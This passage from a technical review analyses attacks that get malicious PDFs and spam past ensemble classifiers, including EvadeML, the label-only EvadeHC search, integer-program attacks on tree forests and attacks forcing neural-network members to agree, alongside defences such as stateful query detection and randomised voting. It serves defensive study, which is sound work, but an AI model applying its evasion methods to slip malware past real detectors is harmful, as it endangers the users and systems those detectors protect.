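They aren't evidence in favour of the check either. An attacker who wants a score below 0.25 can replace the 0.5 in the fitness formula with 0.25 and let the search run longer. Evans later reported a search with that target. Seeing the score also helps the attacker more against the check than against an ordinary vote, because the attacker has to keep lowering it after the majority vote has changed.

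### Variants that fooled the other detector

Xu and colleagues also tested each detector on the variants that EvadeML had made against the other. Variants made against Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 files (77.6%), but variants made against PDFrate evaded Hidost for only two files.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the detectors' features. To evade Hidost, an attacker has to alter the document's structure, which also changes many of the counts and positions that PDFrate measures. The changes that evade PDFrate, however, have little effect on the structural paths that determine Hidost's classification.

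An attacker with a private copy of Hidost could therefore prepare most of these files without querying PDFrate, so hiding PDFrate's scores or limiting submissions wouldn't prevent that. The uncertain band might help more. In the Mimicus tests, files made without PDFrate's training data mostly scored between 0.25 and 0.5, and the variants made against Hidost may have scored in that range too. The 77.6% figure doesn't show whether they did, because it counts evasions of the ordinary verdict.

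The same numbers show how much a second detector helps when an operator runs both and rejects a file if either one flags it. If the attacker has searched only against PDFrate, adding Hidost stops the variants of 498 files. If the attacker has searched only against Hidost, adding PDFrate stops the variants of 112 files. Neither figure applies to an attacker who can query the combined system, because that attacker would search against both detectors at once.

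### A search guided only by "accept" or "reject"

Few real services publish a vote score. Dang and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to get a malicious PDF past an email provider's scanner. The attacker can email versions of the file to their own account but learns only which ones arrive, and the provider may block the attacker after too many attempts.

Xu and colleagues had expected that hiding the score would make a search like theirs much harder and perhaps infeasible. Without the score, an attacker can't tell which of two rejected variants came closer to passing.

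EvadeHC gets around this by counting changes. If an attacker keeps altering a malicious file at random, two things eventually happen: the malware stops working, and the detector accepts the file. The attacker needs the detector to accept the file first. EvadeHC counts how many changes each event takes and scores the file by the difference:

score = changes until the malware breaks − changes until the detector accepts

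EvadeHC measures its progress using two yes-or-no answers, whether the malware still works and whether the detector accepts the file. For one typical file tested against Hidost, the malware broke after about 42 changes and the detector accepted the file after about 60, which gives a score of −18. Another version of the file that broke after 45 changes and passed after 50 would score −5, so it would be a better place to continue the search. A positive score means that the detector accepted a version in which the malware still worked.

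At the usual thresholds, EvadeHC evaded both detectors, PDFrate and Hidost, for all 500 files. Against PDFrate, most files took no more than 494 queries to the detector, and the hardest took 786. A simpler search, which tried random sequences of changes without measuring progress, needed about 1,500 queries for most files. Against Hidost, EvadeHC needed at least 427 queries and the random search at least 1,131.

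Several hundred submissions of similar files from one email account would be conspicuous, but less so if the attacker spread them over many accounts. An attacker with an offline copy of the detector could test all the files in private.

### What stricter thresholds achieved

Dang and colleagues then made the detectors stricter and allowed at most 2,500 detector queries per file. They compared EvadeHC with the random search and with their own run of Xu and colleagues' method, which still used the scores. Hidost's usual threshold is an SVM score of 0, so lowering it to −0.75 makes Hidost also reject files that score between −0.75 and 0, which it would normally classify as benign. The table shows the share of the 500 files for which each search succeeded.

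| Detector and threshold | EvadeHC (accept or reject) | Score-guided search | Random search (accept or reject) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, 0.45 | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| PDFrate, 0.40 | 67% | 52% | 38% |
| PDFrate, 0.35 | 35% | 26% | 5% |
| Hidost, −0.25 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Hidost, −0.50 | 86% | 72% | 57% |
| Hidost, −0.75 | 62% | 50% | 8% |

Lowering PDFrate's threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 made evasion considerably harder. EvadeHC had needed at most 786 queries for any file at 0.5, but at 0.35 it failed on 65% of the files even with 2,500 queries. It still succeeded on about 175 files, and an attacker often needs only one file to evade detection.

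The experiment set the 2,500-query limit. In the failed cases, EvadeHC hadn't found an evasive variant by then, but some of those files might have evaded detection after 5,000 queries. The table is therefore most useful to an operator who can limit how often people query the detector.

Dang and colleagues didn't report how many benign files the stricter detectors would reject. For PDFrate, they relied on its designers' statement that thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 hardly affect accuracy. That is roughly true of overall accuracy, but false alarms can still increase several-fold, as they did for the University model. They gave no comparable figure for Hidost, so it is hard to judge whether a threshold of −0.75 is practical.

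The EvadeHC experiments didn't test a threshold of 0.25, the lower edge of the usual uncertain band. EvadeHC's success against PDFrate fell by about 33 percentage points each time the threshold dropped by 0.05, and a straight line through those results would reach zero just below 0.30. I wouldn't put much weight on that line, since it has only three points and its slope depends on the query limit, but it suggests that a threshold of 0.25 would have kept this attack from succeeding on most files within 2,500 queries.

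EvadeHC could run unchanged against an ensemble with an uncertain band, because the attacker can count a file as rejected if it is held back as uncertain.

### Does hiding the scores help?

Surprisingly, the attacker in the table who saw only accept or reject did better than the one who saw scores, by 9 to 15 percentage points on PDFrate and 12 to 14 on Hidost at the two strictest settings.

Dang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, EvadeHC measures both how close the malware is to breaking and how close the detector is to accepting the file, while the score-guided search finds damage only after it has happened. Second, a classification score may be a poor guide to how much work remains.

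The comparison needs some care, though. Dang and colleagues turned off EvadeML's reuse of successful sequences, which had helped it a great deal. They also matched the two searches on detector queries, approximately, but not on sandbox runs. EvadeML uses one sandbox run per variant, whereas EvadeHC typically used about two and a half for every detector query at the usual threshold. Matching only detector queries is fair if the detector is the bottleneck, because an attacker can run a sandbox as often as they like. But EvadeHC had more information overall, even though it had less from the detector.

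The result shows that hiding scores isn't enough to protect a detector, and an operator should assume that a patient attacker can evade it without them. The operator still loses little by hiding them, and they might help an attacker, who could presumably combine them with EvadeHC's counts.

Dang and colleagues also say that their results make another defence ineffective, in which the detector picks at random among models trained on separate features. Their experiments don't support this, because the team assumed a detector that always gives the same answer to the same file, and EvadeHC's shortcuts for finding the point of acceptance depend on consistent answers. Later in the same discussion, they suggest randomising verdicts near the threshold as a possible defence and say that it needs more study.

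### Query attacks on other voting ensembles

Apart from the search that Evans reported, nobody seems to have published a query attack on a detector with an uncertain band. The closest later evidence is in *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023), which reports attacks on six malware classifiers designed to resist evasion. Two were voting ensembles, one using a majority vote and the other a veto, in which a single malicious vote rejects a program. The attacker saw only the final label. The tests used about 230 malicious samples from each of three collections, two of Android apps and one of Windows programs, and altered the feature vectors instead of real files.

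An attacker who chose changes at random evaded the classifiers more than 70% of the time on average. Veto voting was the only method that partly limited this attack, and the evasion rate against it still reached about 50%. That rate rose above 60% when the attacker also had the training data. In most cases, the attacker needed 100 queries or fewer to evade detection.

Rashid and Such didn't test a disagreement check, but the veto results are directly relevant to one. To pass a veto, a malicious program has to get a benign vote from every member. Its vote score is then 0 and its mutual agreement is 1, so no uncertain band could flag it, however wide. A query attack can therefore produce complete agreement on the wrong answer. This should be much harder against PDFrate's 1,000 trees than against an ensemble of several models, but an attacker facing the usual band needs benign votes from only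 three quarters of the trees.

A veto can produce many false positives because one alarm is enough to reject a file, but how many depends on what the members examine. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) describes an ensemble that examines each main branch of a PDF's structure separately and rejects the file if any branch looks malicious. Its false positive rate was 0.07% on a test set with 2,698 benign PDFs, the same as for an ordinary neural network. That is only about two files, so the true rate could easily be a few times higher.

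### Detecting the search itself

A weakness of query attacks is that the attacker has to submit many related files, a pattern that can't be seen in any single file. Dang and colleagues suggested that a detector could remember earlier submissions and look for groups of similar ones. This is called a stateful defence.

Rashid and Such built MalProtect to defend malware detectors against this kind of attack. It stores the last 10,000 queries from all users together, since an attacker may have many accounts. It compares each new query with the stored ones and with the training data, looking for signs such as an unusually close match to an earlier query or an unusual number of features. A small trained model combines these signs and decides whether an attack is in progress. If so, MalProtect returns "malware" without running the classifier, so the attacker sees what looks like an ordinary rejection.

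With MalProtect in place, the random attacker's evasion rate never exceeded about 18%, and the attacker with the training data reached about 20%. MalProtect typically detected an attack within two to seven queries. Three stateful defences based on earlier work in other fields did much worse, with the random attack succeeding more than 60% of the time in most cases. Rashid and Such attribute this to the fact that attackers often alter malware by replacing features instead of making many tiny adjustments, so successive queries can look quite different.

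They also tried an adaptive attack that used full knowledge of MalProtect to make its queries less alike, but it gained little. This is encouraging, but they designed the attack themselves and tested it with only one underlying classifier. Someone trying harder to break MalProtect might do better.

The size of the memory could also be a problem. A large email provider might fill it with 10,000 attachments within minutes, so an attacker who waited longer between queries would never have two in memory at once. The provider could store more, but checking a query against 10,000 others took up to 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, and the time grows in proportion to the number stored. With a million stored queries, the same software could take 40 to 60 seconds per file, although Rashid and Such expect faster hardware and distributed computing to cut this considerably.

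A stateful defence also depends on the attacker searching with the real detector. If the attacker uses a private copy, or another detector whose evasive files also fool the real one, the operator may see only the finished file.

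## What can an attacker do who knows the whole detector?

An attacker who knows every tree in the ensemble can calculate the smallest change to a file's features that would get it past the detector, without trial and error. Kantchelian and colleagues showed how to do this by rewriting the search as a mixed integer linear program. Such a program minimises a quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities, and some of its unknowns must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers can find the best answer and prove that no better one exists.

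### Three trees as an integer program

Suppose an ensemble has three made-up trees that look only at a PDF's fonts and pages:

- Tree A votes malicious if the file has fewer than 4 fonts.
- Tree B votes malicious if the file has fewer than 6 fonts and fewer than 3 pages.
- Tree C votes malicious if the file has fewer than 5 pages.

A malicious PDF with 1 font and 1 page gets three malicious votes out of three. The attacker can add fonts and pages but can't remove any, and each added font or page counts as one change.

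The program has one variable for each test, which is 1 if the file passes the test and 0 if it doesn't:

- p₁: fewer than 4 fonts
- p₂: fewer than 6 fonts
- p₃: fewer than 3 pages
- p₄: fewer than 5 pages

It also has one variable for each leaf, equal to 1 if the file reaches that leaf. Trees A and C each have a malicious leaf (a₁ and c₁) and a benign leaf (a₂ and c₂). Tree B has a malicious leaf b₁, a benign leaf b₂ for files with fewer than 6 fonts but at least 3 pages, and a benign leaf b₃ for files with 6 or more fonts.

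Consistency constraints stop the solver from inventing an impossible file. A file with fewer than 4 fonts also has fewer than 6, so p₁ ≤ p₂, and likewise p₃ ≤ p₄. Further constraints put the file in exactly one leaf of each tree and make that leaf match the tests:

a₁ + a₂ = 1 and a₁ = p₁

b₁ + b₂ + b₃ = 1, b₁ + b₂ = p₂ and b₁ ≤ p₃ ≤ 1 − b₂

c₁ + c₂ = 1 and c₁ = p₄

One more constraint requires the attack to succeed. Under an ordinary vote, at most half of the trees may vote malicious:

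(a₁ + b₁ + c₁) / 3 ≤ 0.5

The solver looks for the cheapest file that meets all these constraints:

minimise 3(1 − p₁) + 2(1 − p₂) + 2(1 − p₃) + 2(1 − p₄)

The first two terms measure the change in the number of fonts. Going from 1 font to 4 adds 3, and going on to 6 adds another 2. The last two terms do the same for pages.

This example is small enough to solve by hand. The tests divide all files into nine groups, and the table shows the file in each group that the attacker can make with the least change to the original.

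| | 1 page | 3 pages | 5 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 font | 3 malicious votes, cost 0 | 2 malicious votes, cost 2 | 1 malicious vote, cost 4 |
| 4 fonts | 2 malicious votes, cost 3 | 1 malicious vote, cost 5 | 0 malicious votes, cost 7 |
| 6 fonts | 1 malicious vote, cost 5 | 1 malicious vote, cost 7 | 0 malicious votes, cost 9 |

The cheapest way past an ordinary vote is to add 4 pages, which turns trees B and C together.

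### What the uncertain band changes

An attacker facing the disagreement check has to get the vote score down to the lower edge of the uncertain band. In the integer program, this changes only the limit on the score:

(a₁ + b₁ + c₁) / 3 ≤ 0.25

With three trees, the attacker can't leave any malicious votes. The smallest change that works now produces a file with 4 fonts and 5 pages. This change has a size of 7 instead of 4 and involves two features instead of one.

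The 75% comes from a calculation on invented trees, not a published test, and it depends entirely on those trees. If tree A also voted malicious on files with fewer than 5 pages, adding 4 pages would change all three votes, and the attacker would need no further changes to get past the band. If tree A instead tested for a script that the malware can't work without, the attacker could never change its vote, so adding 4 pages would still defeat the ordinary vote but no change would defeat the check. The only general rule is that a lower edge never makes evasion easier, because any file that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one.

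An attacker can also attack the band with any method for evading an ordinary forest. For example, suppose a forest has 1,000 trees and accepts a file only if at most 250 vote malicious. This rule is equivalent to adding 500 trees that always vote malicious and taking an ordinary vote of all 1,500. A file passes that vote if at most 750 trees vote malicious, which happens exactly when at most 250 of the original trees do.

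The operator can run the same program on known malware with several different lower edges to see how much each edge adds to the attacker's effort.

### How easily did real forests give way?

Kantchelian and colleagues tested their method on classifiers that tell a handwritten 2 from a 6, using images from MNIST, a standard collection. Each image's 784 pixels are the features. A random forest of 80 trees misclassified 0.20% of the test images, and an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees misclassified 0.25%.

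They then took 100 images that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would alter each model's answer. They measured change in four ways: the number of pixels changed, the total change, the straight-line distance, and the largest change to any one pixel. The two tree ensembles were the easiest to evade on all four measures. The other five models included a neural network, two linear classifiers and an SVM with a curved boundary.

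The comparison somewhat favours the SVM, which looked hardest to evade. The solver found the smallest possible change that evades the trees, whereas the attacks on the SVM and the neural network used methods that could miss smaller changes.

Digits are also easier to attack than malware, because each pixel can change independently. The integer program can include some links between features, such as a rule that exactly one of several features must be present. But an attack on malware would need rules for everything that keeps the malicious file working, and those are much harder to write.

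As with EvadeML, these results aren't evidence against the disagreement check, because the search only had to switch the majority. A test of the check would need to set the lower edge of the band as the solver's target, and nobody seems to have published one.

### Faster searches

Solving the integer program can take a long time. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Many ensembles produced by ordinary training are easier than the worst case, but a solver can still take hours on them.

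The faster method repeatedly makes the single-feature change that moves the ensemble's score furthest towards the wrong label, until the label changes. To save time, at each step it goes through each tree once and skips any branch that the input could reach only by changing two or more features. The total change may not be the smallest that would change the label.

On the three toy trees, the first step of the search would raise the page count to 5 and flip two votes, which is enough to get past an ordinary vote. Against the band, an attacker would run the search for one more step, which would add fonts.

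*An efficient adversarial attack for tree ensembles* (2020) describes another shortcut, which represents an input by the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree, and searches by moving to lists that differ in one leaf. On ensembles of up to hundreds of trees, the search could be thousands of times faster than the integer program.

Random forests are also vulnerable to decision-based attacks, which, like EvadeHC, use only the final label. They can even be easier to evade than a single SVM or an SVM ensemble, for both white-box and black-box attackers.

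An attacker with many inputs to attack can also save time. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, found that successful attacks on one ensemble keep changing the same few features. On two datasets they examined closely, one of digits and one of web spam, fewer than 10% of the features were each changed in more than 5% of the 10,000 attacks.

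The method first attacks a few hundred inputs to learn which features matter. It then holds all other features fixed and removes the branches that this makes unreachable, leaving a much smaller ensemble to search. Any evasion found this way also works against the full ensemble. The smaller search can miss evasions, so a slower "mixed" version runs the full search when the quick one fails.

Across ten datasets, the quick version made the exact search on random forests 2.7 to 25.4 times faster. In the best case, a run of 10,000 attacks would drop from 5.6 hours to about 13 minutes. The mixed version was at most about seven times faster, and on one dataset it saved no time. On average, the quick version missed 6.4% of the evasions a full search would have found, which would matter little to an attacker with many files to try.

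Forests took longer to attack than boosted trees. On six of the ten datasets, the full exact search on a forest reached a six-hour limit before it had tried all 10,000 inputs. The search also slowed as trees were added or made deeper, so an exact attack on a forest like PDFrate's, with 1,000 fully grown trees, could be slow. This offers limited protection, since an attacker can settle for an approximate answer.

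Veritas, one of the two attacks that Cascioli and colleagues accelerated, is especially relevant to the disagreement check. It sets a limit on the size of the change and looks for the most confident wrong answer within that limit, rather than the smallest change that alters the label. Against a malware detector, this would mean looking for the lowest vote score within the limit. On the toy trees, an attacker with a limit of 4 could get down to one malicious vote, and one with a limit of 7 could get down to none. Cascioli and colleagues counted label changes and didn't report how far the trees still disagreed, so their results don't show how often Veritas would get below 0.25.

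### Attacks that make neural networks agree

Researchers have tested disagreement as a defence most thoroughly on neural networks that classify images. Like SVMs, these networks have smooth scores, so an attacker can use gradients to attack all the members at once.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three defences that combine several weaker ones. Two of the three detect disagreement. The attacker knew everything about the networks and the defence, and tried to fool them while changing the image as little as possible.

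The defence most like mutual agreement is the ensemble of specialists, which Abbasi and Gagné had proposed earlier that year. One generalist network recognises all ten digits, and twenty specialists each recognise only some of them. An attack that fools the generalist should fail against some of the specialists, so the system can reject an image if too few members agree. Abbasi and Gagné had found that agreement fell when the attacker didn't know about the defence.

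The new attack minimised a sum with one term for every network that could vote for the chosen wrong digit:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (J₁(x′) + J₂(x′) + …)

Here x is the original image and x′ the altered one, so the first term measures the size of the change. Each J penalizes one network for not choosing the wrong digit, and c sets how much the penalties count. The attack succeeded on every image. The generalist and all the relevant specialists voted for the wrong digit, so no agreement threshold could have flagged these images.

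Fooling every member of the ensemble took an average change 81% larger than fooling a single network, though He and colleagues considered it still too small to notice. They didn't measure how much change it would take to fool only a majority of the same ensemble, so this doesn't show how much extra change an attacker must make because of an uncertain band.

The second defence, feature squeezing, comes from Xu, Evans and Qi, the team behind EvadeML. One network classifies each image as it is, with fewer colours, and after smoothing. If the three results differ too much, the system treats the image as an attack. The defence had been 99.7% accurate on digits against attackers who didn't know about it.

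He et al. evaded the detector on every image they tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the altered images had an average disagreement score of 0.168, lower than the originals' 0.225, so a stricter threshold would have flagged many ordinary images too.

The third defence combined three attack detectors and raised an alarm if any one of them did. Evading all three took about 60% more change than evading an undefended network. Attacks on one detector often fooled another, but not equally in both directions. In one pair, 96% of the attacks on the first detector also fooled the second, while only 21% of the attacks on the second fooled the first. PDFrate and Hidost showed a similar imbalance.

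He et al. concluded that combining weak defences doesn't make a strong one. That is fair for images, where a tiny change made 81% larger is still tiny. In malware, the same increase could matter if it forced the attacker to alter something the malware needs to function. The attacks were also fast, taking at most three minutes per altered image, according to *Adaptive and Diverse Techniques for Generating Adversarial Examples* (He, 2018).

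### Does adding more members help?

Perhaps those ensembles were too small or their members too similar. *ATHENA* (2020) proposes using many weak members, each given a differently altered version of the input. One network might be trained on images turned on their side and another on blurred ones, and the ensemble combines their answers by voting or averaging.

In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020), Liao, Cheng and colleagues tested a defence of this kind on digits, using 72 transformations. Fourteen were reversible, such as rotating, flipping or shifting the image. The other 58, such as blurring and compressing, lose information and so cannot be exactly reversed.

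The ensemble of 14 members based on the reversible transformations classified about 99% of ordinary images correctly. The simplest attack targeted a single member and relied on the others making the same mistake. With PGD, a strong gradient method, this attack lowered the ensemble's accuracy to 33% on average. Attacking a network outside the ensemble, trained on unaltered images, was almost as effective. Attacking only the weakest member was the most effective, lowering the ensemble's accuracy to about 15%.

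These attacks made large changes. Two subtler attack methods, C&W and DeepFool, hardly affected the ensemble when they targeted a single member. Liao and colleagues then combined the changes needed for each member, dropping members from the calculation once they were fooled. This lowered accuracy to around 70% with C&W and around 20% with DeepFool. The ensemble's accuracy under attacks on one member was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy under attacks on all of them.

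Ensembles based on irreversible transformations kept about 50% accuracy against PGD, roughly 10 percentage points more than those based on reversible ones. Adding more of these members made little difference, and Liao and colleagues concluded that most of the protection came from the irreversible transformations. The 50% figure may overstate the protection, because their combined attack can't handle irreversible transformations and they had to use a weaker one.

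### Why different gradients aren't enough

An obvious remedy is to train the members so that their gradients point in different directions. A change to an input that causes one member to misclassify it should then have little effect on the others.

The flaw is that an attacker can combine changes. Suppose one member uses only the font count and another only the page count. Their gradients are at right angles, and adding fonts doesn't affect the second member. But a file with more fonts and more pages can evade both. For small changes, this is impossible only if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, which is unlikely for two members trained to detect the same malware.

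Separate gradients can still force the attacker to make a larger change, depending on how one measures it. Suppose each of 100 members relies on its own feature, and changing that feature by one unit flips that member's vote. An attacker has to change 50 features to pass an ordinary vote and 75 to pass the disagreement check, which is 50% more. The straight-line distance rises by only 22%, from √50 to √75. The largest change to any one feature is one unit in both cases, so by that measure the disagreement check doesn't require a larger change.

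A gradient also describes a score only near the point where it is computed. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, point out that two members' decision boundaries can run very close together even when their gradients are at right angles almost everywhere, so one small step can cross both boundaries. They proved limits on how often an attack on one network also fools another. These limits depend on how similar the networks' gradients are and how smooth the networks are, meaning how slowly their gradients change from point to point. Their method therefore trains the members to be smooth and to have dissimilar gradients.

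Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, broke the problem down further. They treat each member's score as a straight line near the input and use the squared error as the loss, a measure of how wrong an answer is. The result is:

ensemble's loss under attack = members' average loss under attack − prediction diversity − gradient diversity − cross diversity

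Prediction diversity measures how much the members' predictions differ before the attack. Gradient diversity depends on both the lengths and the directions of the gradients. Cross diversity combines how wrong each member already is with how steeply its score changes. In one example, two ensembles have the same average angle between gradients and the same average loss per member, but their worst-case losses are 8 and about 7.2.

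The first term on the right is high if every member is easy to fool, and diversity may then not reduce the ensemble's loss enough. Guo and colleagues tested GAL, which trains members to have different gradients but doesn't train them on attacked images. Its accuracy against the stronger attacks was below 0.4% on all three image collections.

Their own method trains each member on attacked images and adds a term that rewards diversity. On digits, it kept 94% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Most of the protection came from making the individual members harder to fool. In a separate comparison with and without the diversity term, the term added only 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

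### What carries over to trees and SVMs

An attacker who knows the whole detector can aim directly for agreement among its members. The attack on the specialists needs little adaptation for SVMs. The attacker could add up one penalty per SVM and stop once three quarters of the SVMs vote benign. Dropping members that are already fooled, as Liao and colleagues did, would suit this goal better than following the averaged gradient of all the members. For trees, the attacker can pursue the same goal without gradients by using the integer program or its faster substitutes.

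An attacker can also make the members agree more easily when there are only two classes. In malware detection, a malicious file has only one wrong label, so all the members it fools agree. When an attack fools several digit classifiers, they may choose different wrong digits, and the disagreement can reveal the attack. Guo and colleagues make use of this by training members to make different mistakes under attack.

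The size of the changes in the image tests doesn't apply to malware. An attacker can adjust every pixel of an image slightly, but malware has to keep working, and the attacker may be unable to change some of its features. This could make the check more effective for malware than for images, provided that enough ensemble members rely on features the attacker can't change. Adding trees trained on the same features as the existing ones won't achieve this, just as adding members didn't help in the image tests.

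Feature bagging sets a rough minimum on how many features an attacker must change. In Smutz and Stavrou's best SVM ensemble, each SVM used about 20 of the 202 features. If every SVM votes malicious on a file and the attacker then changes features at random, the SVMs that use none of the changed features will still vote malicious. After 7 changes, about 48% of the SVMs are still unaffected, and it takes 13 changes to bring this below 25%. An attacker would therefore need at least about 7 changes to pass an ordinary vote and 13 to pass the disagreement check.

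This is another calculation, not a test result. The real numbers could be higher, because an SVM may still vote malicious after one of its features changes, or somewhat lower if the attacker knows which features the SVMs share. In any case, 13 is far below the 68 features that Mimicus could influence. The calculation doesn't apply to PDFrate's forest, where each tree can draw on many more features.

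For the forest, a researcher could answer much of this with an exact search that lets the solver change only those 68 features and requires a vote score of 0.25 or less. If the solver proved that no solution exists, no file within those limits could get past the check. Any solution it did find might not correspond to a working PDF.

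## Can training or randomness make the votes harder to turn?

A vote is easy to turn when one change to a file affects many members at once, as often happens in an ordinary random forest. In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang and Chen (2018) trained a forest of 100 trees on 4,601 emails with 57 features, mostly the frequencies of words and symbols. Nine features each appeared in at least 80 trees, and 22 appeared in at least 50. A spammer who changes a few of the most widely used features can therefore influence nearly every tree.

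An operator can respond by varying which members vote, training them on attacks, or controlling which features each member uses. Controlling the features can give a guarantee, but it reduces accuracy somewhat.

### Drawing the voters at random

Yang and Chen's defence starts in training, where it discourages trees from relying on features that are easy to exploit. They first grow an ordinary forest and calculate a number for every split in it:

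d = |p₁ − p₂| · n / N

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of malicious examples on the two sides of the split, n is the number of training examples that reach it, and N is the total number. If d is high, many inputs reach the split, and moving one across it would probably change its label. For each feature, they take the highest d in each tree, average it over the forest, and turn the average into a weight:

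w = e^(−r·d/c)

Here c is how hard the feature is to change, and r sets how heavily to penalise vulnerable features. With r at 1.5 and c at 1, a feature with an average d of 0.53 gets a weight of 0.45, and one with an average d of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.98. The method then grows a new forest, multiplying each candidate split's usual score by the weight of its feature.

The method sorts the trees into clusters so that trees in different clusters share few features. At prediction time, the detector draws a few trees at random from every cluster for each input, and only those vote. For the emails, Yang and Chen used ten clusters and drew five trees from each.

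A spam filter with three trees illustrates the idea. Tree 1 looks at the word "remove" and at dollar signs, tree 2 at exclamation marks and the string "000", and tree 3 at dollar signs and capital letters. For one example email, the spammer can fool tree 1 by changing only the dollar signs. If all three trees vote and the majority decides, the spammer has to change the dollar signs and the capital letters. If the filter draws trees 1 and 2 and accepts the email only when both vote "not spam", the spammer has to change three features.

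But the third change comes from the stricter rule, not from the randomness. A filter that always used all three trees and required all of them to vote "not spam" would force four changes. The random draw gives the spammer the option of making only three, because an email with three changes gets through whenever the filter draws trees 1 and 2, though not when it draws trees 2 and 3. A spammer sending a million copies might be satisfied if half of them got through.

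Yang and Chen tested the full method on the emails and on 45,390 network traffic records with 14 features each. Their simulated attacker took 50 malicious inputs and replaced randomly chosen features with typical benign values, one at a time, until the detector accepted each input. The attacker noted which feature's replacement had changed the decision, ranked the features by how often this happened, and replaced them in that order on new inputs.

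With up to four changes per email, this attacker evaded an ordinary forest 64% of the time and the new method 35% of the time. With up to three changes on the network data, the rates were 95% and 55%. With no limit on changes, the attacker needed an average of 8.9 to get an email past the new method, compared with 4.1 for the ordinary forest. Without an attack, the new method's detection rates were close to the ordinary forest's. On the network data, evading the weighted forest without random draws took about as many changes as evading the full method, so by that measure the draws helped only with the emails.

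### What if the attacker averages over the draws?

The attacker in these tests learned a single order in which to change features, and even the version with full knowledge of the trees used the same trial and error. Yang and Chen report no attack on the average vote of the whole pool, which would be the obvious one. Fifty trees are a sample of the pool, so their vote score is usually close to the pool's, and a file that nearly every tree in the pool labels benign will pass almost any such sample.

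Random draws also give the attacker repeated chances. Suppose 35% of the trees in a large pool vote that a file is malicious, and the detector draws 50 trees and flags any vote score above 0.25. A vote of the whole pool would always flag the file, but the random draw lets it through about one time in 15, so an attacker who submits it ten times has a roughly even chance of getting it through. The operator could make the draw depend on the file's contents, so that the same file always gets the same trees, but any trivial change to the file would produce a new draw.

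Zhang, Li and Ren (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection*, did test an attacker who averages. Their ensemble consists of SVMs, and it comes from the same line of research as the gradient correlation study described earlier. The training algorithm begins with no features and adds one at a time, each time choosing the feature that gives the highest value of

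G + λS

where G is the classifier's estimated accuracy, S is the average number of changes an attacker would need, and λ sets the balance between them. After each addition, it trains an SVM on the features chosen so far and puts that SVM in a bank. To classify an input, the detector draws three SVMs from the bank and takes a majority vote.

In the white-box test, the attacker knew every SVM in the bank but not which three would vote, and followed the average gradient of the bank. The table gives the average number of features the attacker had to change when the SVMs were linear:

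| Detector | Spam emails | PDFs | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single SVM, all features | 4.08 | 5.61 | 10.44 |
| Single SVM, selected features | 4.41 | 9.60 | 8.00 |
| 100 SVMs, random half of the features each | 5.21 | 6.48 | 11.17 |
| Three SVMs drawn from the bank | 5.43 | 12.01 | 11.28 |

On PDFs, evading the new method took about twice as many changes as evading a single SVM. On emails and digits, the new method was hardly better than an ordinary feature-bagged ensemble. SVMs with curved boundaries gave similar results on emails and PDFs, but on digits a single SVM using all the features was slightly harder to evade than the new method.

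Feature selection alone accounts for more than half of the gain on PDFs, since it raised the number of changes from 5.61 to 9.60 without any random draw. Zhang, Li and Ren report no comparison between the draw and a vote of the whole bank, which would be needed to isolate the draw's effect. They also don't report how often a finished evasive file would pass a second draw. The method classified 94.5% of emails correctly, slightly fewer than the feature-bagged ensemble's 95.7%.

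This bank of SVMs would be a poor basis for a disagreement check because the SVMs will tend to agree. Each one has all the features of the one before it, and the detector uses only those with more than half of the full set, so any three share most of their features. PDFrate's SVMs already tended to agree with only an eighth of the features each.

### Training on attacks

Kantchelian and colleagues tried to make an ensemble harder to evade by including evasive examples throughout its training, a method they call adversarial boosting. The method suits boosted trees because the algorithm adds trees one at a time.

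Before adding each tree, they used their fast search to alter up to 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images of the digits 2 and 6, choosing the changes that most misled the current ensemble. They trained the next tree on the original and altered images, all with the correct labels, then replaced the altered images with a new set for the following round. Over 1,000 rounds, the ensemble trained on more than 11 million altered images, but never on more than 24,000 images at once.

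The hardened ensemble didn't lose accuracy. Its test error was 0.20% instead of 0.25%, a difference of one image in 1,990. An attacker had to change more pixels to evade it than to evade any of the other models, including the SVM that had previously been the hardest to evade. The true margin may be smaller than measured, because the exact solver was still running after a day and Kantchelian and colleagues had to use the best evasions it found within an hour.

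The hardened ensemble was easier to evade than the original by the other three measures (total change, straight-line distance and largest change to one pixel). The training had simulated an attacker who changes a few pixels a lot, and it left the ensemble more exposed to one who changes many pixels a little. Šrndić and Laskov found a similar problem with PDFrate, where training on simulated mimicry helped only against attacks that matched the simulation.

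This weakness would matter less for detectors like Drebin and Hidost. Their features are all yes-or-no facts, which an attacker can't change by small amounts, so the total change is the number of features changed. PDFrate lacks this protection because its features include counts and sizes, which can be changed slightly.

Boosted trees add up scores instead of casting equal votes, so these results don't directly show how a hardened forest would vote. An operator could retrain a whole forest on evasive files in repeated rounds, but would need a good simulation of what attackers can do.

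### Features that malware can't do without

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2019) examines how realistic that simulation has to be. It compares training on real evasive PDFs made by EvadeML with training on altered feature vectors, which is far more convenient but less realistic.

Tong and colleagues hardened four detectors, each a single SVM. Two used structural paths: the original Hidost detector and a later version that merges equivalent paths, which leaves 961 features. The other two were imitations of PDFrate. In each round, they attacked the detector, added the evasive examples to the training data and retrained. They then tested the hardened detectors against EvadeML.

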